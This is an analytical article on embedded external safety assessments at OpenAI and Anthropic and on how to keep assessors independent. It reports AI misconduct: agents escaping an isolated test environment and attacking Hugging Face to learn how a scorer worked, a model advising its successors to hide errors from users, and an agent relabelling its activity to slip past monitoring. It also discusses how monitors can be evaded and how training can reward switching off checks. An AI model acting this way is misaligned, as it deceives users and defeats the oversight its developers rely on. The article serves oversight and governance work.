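METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. According to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

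The review found weaknesses in the monitoring, which OpenAI says it has since patched, although the assessors had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the review ended. The researchers had assessed the system as of 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The public summary therefore described a version that was three months old and had since changed. Under the expiry rule that Brundage and colleagues propose, such findings lapse once the company patches the system.

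Even so, the review is good evidence for letting assessors work inside AI companies. Customers can't use the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents, so nobody could have tested it properly with access only to the public models.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

Two METR employees and a researcher from another safety nonprofit investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR's report of 26 August concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If OpenAI had responded only by hiding the answers better, the agents would still have had a reason to break out.

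The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than the investigators could read. Three people working eight hours a day for six days, spending a minute on each item, could read 8,640 of them, or about 12%. The investigators may have done more away from OpenAI's offices, but they wrote that they still had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than those of human researchers.

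Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote more bluntly on X that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details. He also acknowledged that researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

These problems affect some findings more than others. A program can count how many agents posted messages, but someone has to interpret the messages to work out why the agents attacked. The conclusion about the scorer is therefore probably less certain than the number of agents involved.

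A team in this position can check a random sample by hand to measure how far to trust its AI agents. Reading 300 items would take about five hours. If the researchers disagreed with the agents' reading of 30 of them, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 14%. That rate might be acceptable for estimating how many messages discussed the scorer, but not for a claim about the one message that started the attack.

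### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Amodei's call. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

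Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic also expects them to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments, which is a broader task than studying how particular models behave. To verify a commitment to test models before staff use them, for example, the evaluators would need test logs and access records, and would have to choose for themselves which models to look up.

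Anthropic wrote at the time that it was still working out many of the details, so its announcement shows what the company intended rather than what Faculty has seen. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it would name other evaluators "in the coming weeks" and that Accenture would do similar work for other AI developers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic was also talking to METR about taking part. METR had already read the passages that Anthropic removed from its February Risk Report, but Anthropic wrote that report and chose its contents, whereas an embedded evaluator could start from the underlying records.

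### OpenAI's agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire

OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Most earlier outside tests took place shortly before a release. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the new assessments focus on training and on OpenAI's internal use of its models, because some evaluators argue that a check just before release can miss behaviour that appears earlier.

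METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. METR can sample transcripts, monitoring records and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the run. METR decides what to investigate and how to test the model, within that run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI.

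This lets METR study one run in some depth, but METR would miss a problem that arose only in a smaller run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

METR's second assessment would examine whether OpenAI's monitors recognise bad behaviour when it happens. The two organisations had reached only a preliminary agreement on it and were still discussing its scope. It would be a good opportunity for METR to check the fixes from the July review by repeating every attack that worked then and publishing how many still work.

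Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe enough.

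Suppose OpenAI runs a test and reports that a model deceived users in 2% of conversations. Transluce could read a sample of the conversations that the test marked as honest. If it found deception in another 3%, the test would be missing more than half of the deceptive conversations. Transluce would need the transcripts to do this, because the published score would be 2% whether or not the test had missed any.

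The pilot should end around mid-January 2027. Transluce can publish results only for released models, so its findings about the internal model won't be public. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment early in 2027. Infobae reports that Transluce also wants to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will use their own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. They will publish some of what they learn, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but if Goodfire helps to correct a model, someone else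 should judge whether the correction worked.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against the people who control them, has the largest team whose size has been published. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, roughly 500 working days in total. The two researchers in the July review had a combined 32 working days at most. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several studies, so it knows the subject and some of the people.

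A company might assure the public that its models don't try to escape human control. An assessor can't check that directly, because the assurance covers every model, in every situation, for all time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) narrows the subject to subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. OpenAI and Apollo then divide the assurance into four claims. The table matches each claim with evidence that OpenAI has agreed to make available, and the last column gives invented examples of findings that would count against the claim.

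| Claim | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, reward records, reasoning text, records of changes made during training | The model earned more reward when it switched off a check on its work |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | OpenAI's test results; Apollo's own tests on finished models and checkpoints | The model disables a monitor when a task gives it the chance |
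| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | An agent altered the instructions for training its successor |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Reasoning text and monitoring results | The model disabled a monitor, but its reasoning text looked harmless |

The first claim illustrates why assessors need training records. Suppose OpenAI trains a model to repair software. In 500 attempts the model leaves the automatic checks running and earns an average reward of 0.3. In another 100 it switches off a check that its repair would have failed, and earns 0.7. The training has then unintentionally rewarded the model for removing a control. Apollo could find this by comparing rewards with transcripts, whereas someone testing the finished model might see the behaviour but not its cause.

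While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI found and published this itself. Apollo's first claim concerns whether the training rewarded such behaviour, which is harder to determine than whether it occurred.

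The second claim is weaker evidence by itself, because earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. A model might leave every control alone during a test and still disable one in ordinary use. The third claim is therefore necessary, because it covers what models did while OpenAI's staff used them for real work.

The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose a model attempted subversion ten times during internal use, and the monitors had the same independent chance of catching each attempt. If that chance was 50%, they would miss all ten only about 0.1% of the time, so a clean record would be strong evidence. If it was 5%, they would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a clean record would be weak evidence. The chances might also not be independent, because a model that had learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning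 text could evade the monitors every time.

Apollo could estimate the chance of detection by instructing a model to attempt subversion in a sealed test environment, for example 200 times, and counting how many attempts the monitors caught. The estimate would be somewhat too high if a model hides subversion better when acting on its own initiative than when following instructions.

How Apollo defines subversion will also matter. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a test and then attacked Hugging Face. If Apollo counts that as undermining a control, the second claim is already false for the models involved. If it doesn't, all four claims could be true of a model that breaks into other companies' computers.

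Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encouraged and one on the other three claims. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. But OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. If Apollo examined two models used between January and March, its conclusions wouldn't cover a third that staff started using in April. The evidence, which includes samples of logs and interviews, looks closest to AAL-2 on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, but Apollo's review will cover much less than a full audit.

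### Has OpenAI delivered what Altman promised?

The table compares three of the November agreements with METR's reading of employee-like access. It leaves out Goodfire because "deep access", its term for its own arrangement, is too vague to compare. "Not listed" means the published terms for that assessment don't mention the item.

| | An employee studying the same question | Apollo | METR's alignment assessment | Transluce |
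|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Any model the research needs | Selected public and unreleased models, and checkpoints | Checkpoints from one training run | A handful, at least one of them internal |
| Training records | Any relevant run | Data, rewards and reasoning text for agreed models and periods | Samples from the same run | Many transcripts from earlier runs |
| Code | Training code and simulation tools | Code relevant to the four claims | Not listed | Not listed |
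| Staff interviews | Any colleague | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Not listed | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Internal messages | Staff chat channels | None | None | None |

In its general description of the programme, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI also mentions source code and discussions with researchers, but it promises assessors only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

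The agreements come closest to the promise on access to models and training records, which is much better than what testers had in 2025. They fall furthest short on contact with people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in an NPR report carried by WXPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. She thinks conversations with employees are important because employees tell assessors what they are missing. For example, an assessor who reads in an approved document that a test went well has little reason to doubt it until someone mentions that the first three attempts failed.

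Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. Different terms can be reasonable, since a study of training rewards needs different records from a review of tests. OpenAI's control over what they investigate is a more serious problem. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld a particular file.

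Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, calls the partners credible and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, which requires only an independent auditor or evaluator. But he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise, and he worries that OpenAI cited the Accord without mentioning that promise because it is retreating to the easier commitment.

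Transluce likewise describes its own access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is credible because an assessor would normally prefer readers to think it had seen everything.

OpenAI says in its defence that no standards exist yet and that the access will deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, wrote that assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, WXPR reports.

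OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and Anthropic wrote the same in September. This reasonably explains why the work started with pilots and why the four agreements differ. It explains less well why the agreements fall short of the promise, because Altman himself chose the comparison with employees, and METR had described in October what such access could include.

A better reason for companies to be cautious is that an evaluator might take secrets to a rival. But the July review suggests a way to reduce that risk. If researchers can read internal code under escort, on company devices that stay in the building, they could probably read messages from safety channels the same way. OpenAI could first remove private conversations and legal advice, and let the assessor publish the number of messages removed.

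Outsiders will be able to check whether Transluce's access deepens. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The number of approvals alone could mislead. If OpenAI approved 18 of 20 requests, the two it refused might be the only ones that could have shown a safeguard failing. Apollo also has the right to explain the conditions of its work publicly. The older contracts kept their terms confidential, so outsiders could not have compiled most of the table above under them.

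### The October dismissals

How much assessors learn from employees also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but two of them say they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators.

The two accounts could both be true. If OpenAI's rules forbade staff to give evaluators certain information, an employee who did so could have broken the rules and also been dismissed for talking to evaluators. It would then matter what the employees disclosed, whether the evaluators already had permission to see it, and whether OpenAI treats similar disclosures to other outsiders the same way. The public record doesn't settle these questions. The messages and the rules in force when the employees sent them would be much better evidence than either side's description.

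Under the terms that OpenAI agreed with Apollo a month later, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the assessors but isn't on the approved list, according to WXPR. An unlisted employee with a serious concern would have to let the company know that they wanted to speak. After the dismissals, many would probably keep quiet, even if OpenAI never intended to punish anyone for talking. California's SB 53 protects some staff who report violations to the authorities, which don't include private assessors.

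Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI gives an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true, or Apollo establishes the fact independently. Suppose an approved employee says the team skipped a test before staff began using a model. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that it declined. If the test log has no entry for that model, Apollo can report the missing test without relying on the employee.

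This works only if Apollo is allowed to see the log. It also doesn't help an unapproved employee who is afraid to come forward. OpenAI could let such employees contact assessors confidentially, provided they say only which record to examine and don't pass on the record itself. The assessor could then request that record along with several unrelated ones, so the request wouldn't reveal who had spoken.

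## Can an assessor be independent of the company it assesses?

An assessor can be independent enough to trust, but that is unlikely if the company chooses it, pays it and decides whether to invite it back. Experience with accountants and factory inspectors shows how much these arrangements matter. The agreements that AI companies made with assessors in 2026 remove only some of the pressure these arrangements put on assessors.

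A company can influence an assessor in five ways:

- It can pay the assessor, or stop paying.
- It can choose the assessor, or approve the staff the assessor sends.
- It can control what the assessor publishes.
- It can decide whether the assessor gets access next time.
- It can offer the assessor's staff jobs, or invest in the assessor.

An assessor can soften its findings without being bribed. For example, an assessor that hopes to be hired again next year might find that a filter fails in 12 of 400 attempts, write that the filter "performed well overall", and sincerely consider that a fair summary.

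### Enron and its auditor

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Several of Enron's senior finance staff had worked at Andersen. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from the Enron account.

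The team that writes an assessment may depend on a client even when the firm it works for is too large to depend on any one client. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation for them. But the partners in Houston who handled the account had a lot to lose if Enron left. The risk fell on everyone else at Andersen, which stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

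Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and made the lead partner on each audit hand over to someone else after five years. Independent directors, rather than executives, now hire the auditor. A firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top finance executives was on the firm's audit team within the past year. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work.

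The audited company still pays its auditor, and its own board chooses the auditor. In 2023, the Oversight Board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but the figure still suggests that independence rules don't guarantee careful work.

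The same law didn't cover credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks paid these agencies to rate packages of risky mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank went to another.

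Shopping around like this produces misleading ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 20% chance of overrating a particular package. A bank that uses one agency chosen at random gets an inflated rating 20% of the time, while a bank that asks all three and publishes the best rating gets an inflated one 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

### An experiment with factory auditors

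The best evidence on how to make auditors more independent comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). Gujarat already required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it directly.

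The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They left the old system in place at 240 of them, chosen at random, and changed it at the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of from the factory.
3. Engineers remeasured a random sample of about 20% of the auditors' readings.
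4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

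The factories also cut their pollution by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varied between factories), and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. The factories probably did so because the regulator could impose expensive penalties, including closure, and now had believable readings to act on.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the arrangement rather than the auditors' characters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about joint AI testing by governments. It treats independence as depending on who controls the money, computing power and access, as well as on the evaluator.

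A simple model helps explain why the changes worked. Let *V* be the profit an auditor expects from a client's future business, and *d* the extra chance of losing that client after an honest but unfavourable report. Let *q* be the chance that someone catches a false report, and *L* the auditor's loss if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money will lie if:

*dV* > *qL*

Suppose an auditor's future business with a factory is worth $100,000, and an honest report makes losing it 40 percentage points more likely (*d*). Honesty then costs the auditor $40,000 on average. If a false report has a 2% chance of being caught (*q*) and the auditor would lose $500,000 if caught, lying costs only $10,000 on average. Assigning auditors at random brings *d* close to zero, because the factory can't reward or punish the auditor next year. Remeasuring a fifth of the readings raises *q* to about 20%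 and the expected cost of lying to $100,000.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also concerned something a second engineer could measure again. Rechecking works better for questions such as how many attacks a filter blocked than for whether an AI model's behaviour amounts to deception, on which two careful assessors could honestly disagree.

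### Online platforms that choose their auditors

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. The audit covers the company's legal duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates for society. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

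The platform chooses the auditor, under rules much like those for accountants. The auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on its findings.

These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't stop a platform from choosing the auditor it expects to be most lenient, or stop the auditor from worrying about next year's contract. Every platform chooses its own auditor, so there is no comparison group to show whether assigned auditors would report more problems. The regulator could create one by appointing the auditors of a few randomly chosen platforms.

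### The assessors' own rules

No law yet sets similar rules for assessors working inside AI companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between the assessors and the companies. The assessors have proposed some rules themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, founded and chairs the Forum. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent AI assessments.

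The Forum followed it with an open letter on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised employee-like access. More than 200 researchers and others eventually signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

1. Assessors should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
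2. Each company should admit several assessors with different expertise and views, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Assessors should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. Companies shouldn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and assessors need funding that would survive such findings.
5. Assessors should have the same access as senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments.

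Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that assess AI, so they would benefit from wider access and secure funding. But most of the conditions resemble rules that accountants already follow or changes that worked in Gujarat. The conditions are also specific enough to compare with what the companies have agreed to.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic justified this by citing the "importance and urgency" of the work and said the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A consulting firm of Accenture's size can also supply staff faster than a small nonprofit can hire them.

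The bigger difficulty is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell Anthropic's models to large organisations, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. The Forum advises against this kind of relationship in its letter. Like Andersen, Accenture could lose more than the assessment fee if it upset its client. Anthropic could reduce the problem by having Accenture's evaluators report to people with no stake in the joint business, and by letting an unrelated assessor repeat some of their tests.

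Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot at OpenAI, which will provide only computing power, equipment and a place to work. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. CNBC reports that METR was unpaid for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Under all of these arrangements, the company still chooses its assessor. Anthropic chose Accenture, and OpenAI chose its four assessors. OpenAI must also approve each staff member Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, since a careless visitor could leak valuable secrets. But a company could use the same power to reject an assessor's toughest investigator and cite security as the reason. Transluce could make that harder by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and on which of the three grounds.

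Choosing four assessors with different methods makes it harder for OpenAI to get a favourable result from all of them. It would help more if at least two of them examined the same question. Each examines a different subject, so if one overlooks a problem, the others may have no reason to look for it.

### The fight over publication

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

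Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

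The companies have a good case for protecting some secrets. An evaluator who has read one company's training code could take that knowledge to a rival. The companies therefore discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before a report comes out. Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

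Secrets and safety evidence can overlap. Suppose an assessor writes: "The monitor missed 30 of 200 attacks, mainly those that disguised which program was running." OpenAI or Anthropic could reasonably ask the assessor to withhold the second half of the sentence until the company fixes the flaw. But if the company had a right to approve the whole report, it could also delay the first half.

Assessors can publish some specific weaknesses. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts one of the flaws METR later described. An agent could change a single setting to relabel its activity so that the monitoring system ignored it.

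| Assessor | What the company can remove or block | What the assessor can still tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; any result about a model that only OpenAI uses | Whether the restrictions made a meaningful difference to its conclusions |
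| Evaluators new to Anthropic | Potentially the whole report, since Anthropic reserved the right to approve it | Depends on the agreement |

Anthropic's policy on new evaluators matters most for Accenture, whose reporting terms were still unsettled in September. If Accenture, which Anthropic pays, counts as a new evaluator, its reports could also need Anthropic's approval.

The redaction rights in OpenAI's agreements are less worrying if the assessor can describe what is missing. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, which let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with power over OpenAI will see the redacted evidence. The public still has to trust the committee to act on it.

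Charnock and colleagues would give companies only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and let the assessor tell readers whether each redaction matters to its conclusions. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and on certain grounds, including critical intellectual property, which a company could say covers almost anything about how it trains a model. An outside referee could settle disputes over redactions by reading the redacted passage and deciding within, say, ten days.

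### The next invitation

An assessor who takes no money from a company may still want to be invited back. METR and Redwood Research were unusually open about this after investigating the Hugging Face attack. They told readers they had changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to Reuters, they also acknowledged that a concern about deterring companies from inviting investigators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

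The assessors stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. There is no evidence that they hid a serious problem. But their admission shows that concern about future access can affect an assessor's report even if nobody pays for it or threatens anyone. The concern was also partly for the public, who could end up knowing less if a harsh report led every company to refuse access.

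Transluce may face the same pressure, because it will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI to agree on the details of the fuller assessment in 2027. OpenAI could remove that pressure by signing the terms of the 2027 assessment before it sees the first report.

Companies and assessors could agree on access for several years at a time, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends for joint testing programmes. Suppose a company gives an assessor access for three years and can end it early only for a security breach that a referee confirms. The assessor could then publish an unfavourable report in the first year without losing access for the next two. The pressure to avoid unfavourable findings would return in the third year, when the contract came up for renewal, unless someone other than the company chose the next assessor.

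A fixed schedule would also stop a company from inviting assessors only when it expects a good result. Charnock and colleagues see this risk in assessments that require a new agreement each time.

### Jobs, shares and donors

AI companies, assessors and the charities that fund them often hire from the same small group of people. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticized the AI Evaluator Forum for this in two blog posts. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies to charities they support, and from those charities to assessors. He asks whether people would trust a similar group of assessors in the oil or tobacco industry.

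People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, its standard for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, then listed five gaps in it:

- Its checklist asks whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the assessment, but not whether they recently did or have a job offer.
- It bars control by the company under assessment, but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor.
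- It is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues.
- It can't stop the hope of future access from influencing an assessment.
- It allows an assessor's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The checklist's question about employment does not cover talks about a future job. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic at the time, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the question. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the standard required. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

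Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in 2025 in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. This illustrates a gap in AEF-1, which would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it but wouldn't bar it from the work on that ground alone. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An assessor has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it.

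Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, and the Forum could fix much of it by also asking about jobs, consulting and job offers over the past four years, and about any shares that major donors hold in the company or its rivals. His broader criticism, that assessors and AI companies are too closely connected, is harder to act on. Charnock and colleagues object that excluding everyone with past ties to a frontier AI company would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the necessary skills.

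They suggest three partial remedies. Assessors could disclose their conflicts, wait before joining a company they have assessed or one of its competitors, and rotate so that nobody stays at one company too long. But a waiting period makes it harder to recruit skilled people, and rotation means each new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Assessors' colleagues who don't work inside the company could also review the findings, which would be easier to arrange.

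Donors could bias an assessor in either direction. A donor with AI shares might prefer reassuring reports, while one who fears that AI could destroy humanity might prefer alarming ones. David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, but such ties don't show which way its findings lean. Kalkar and colleagues worry more that assessors and company staff who share friends and ideas about which dangers matter may all overlook the same problem. Assessors with other backgrounds, such as hospital safety or fraud investigation, would reduce this risk more than additional disclosure would.

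### Other ways to fund assessments

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company, directly | Large sums are available quickly | The company can reward a lenient assessor |
| Charities and donors | The assessor needs no money from the company | Money is unpredictable, and donors may have shares or strong views |
| A compulsory levy on companies | Companies pay but can't choose | It needs a law and an independent administrator |
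| Government | Assessors answer to the public | Political pressure and low salaries |
| Insurers | An insurer loses money if the assessor is too lenient | It mostly cares about the losses it covers |

Philanthropic funding has grown quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. That is enough for many assessments, but donors can change their minds. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls such support unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start with its members' money.

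A voluntary fund could still leave companies with too much influence. If one company supplied half the money, the administrator might avoid assigning it a demanding assessor for fear that the company would leave the fund. Meta partly addressed this problem for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, by putting an initial $130 million into a trust that it can't take back. But the Board depends on Meta to add more, so the protection weakens as the money runs out.

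Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose a compulsory fund, which would apply much of what worked in Gujarat:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay in advance, with larger fees for bigger or more complicated assessments.
2. An oversight body, which needn't be part of the government, decides which assessors are qualified and checks samples of their work.
3. A separately governed administrator assigns an assessor to each company. The company can object to a conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but can't choose a replacement.
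4. The administrator pays when the assessor completes agreed stages, whatever the findings.

Assessors would not earn more for finding more failures, because a bonus for each failure would encourage them to count trivial problems. The fund would keep money in reserve for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could block those tests.

The cost would be small for the biggest companies. If the fund paid for ten assessments a year at $2 million each and divided the $20 million in proportion to revenue, a company with 5% of the industry's revenue would pay $1 million, and one with 0.1% would pay $20,000. Drug companies already pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency decides which products they may sell.

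A government could also order individual assessments. Britain's financial regulator can require a bank to undergo a review by an outside expert. Either the regulator or the bank appoints the expert, and the bank pays either way. An AI regulator would get a more independent review if it always appointed the expert itself. Such reviews are useful after an incident, but the regulator first has to know that something is wrong.

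Public funding alone doesn't guarantee an assessor access. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, which is publicly funded. Insurers are better placed to get access, because they can refuse to cover a company that won't let an assessor in. But the cover they offer is still too small for a frontier company to fear losing it.

On this evidence, a compulsory fund with an independent administrator looks best for regular assessments. It is the only option in the table that uses the industry's money without letting the company choose its assessor or pay it directly. Philanthropy and direct fees will probably have to pay for assessments until a legislature creates such a fund.

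### Too few assessors, and California's register

Random assignment works only if there are enough qualified assessors to choose from. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI, and a team of that size at each of the Accord's six signatories would require 36 people. If teams changed every year and had to wait a year before returning, the industry would need 72. The number of assessors could rise quickly, since Vals AI, a for-profit assessor, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, but experienced people take longer to train.

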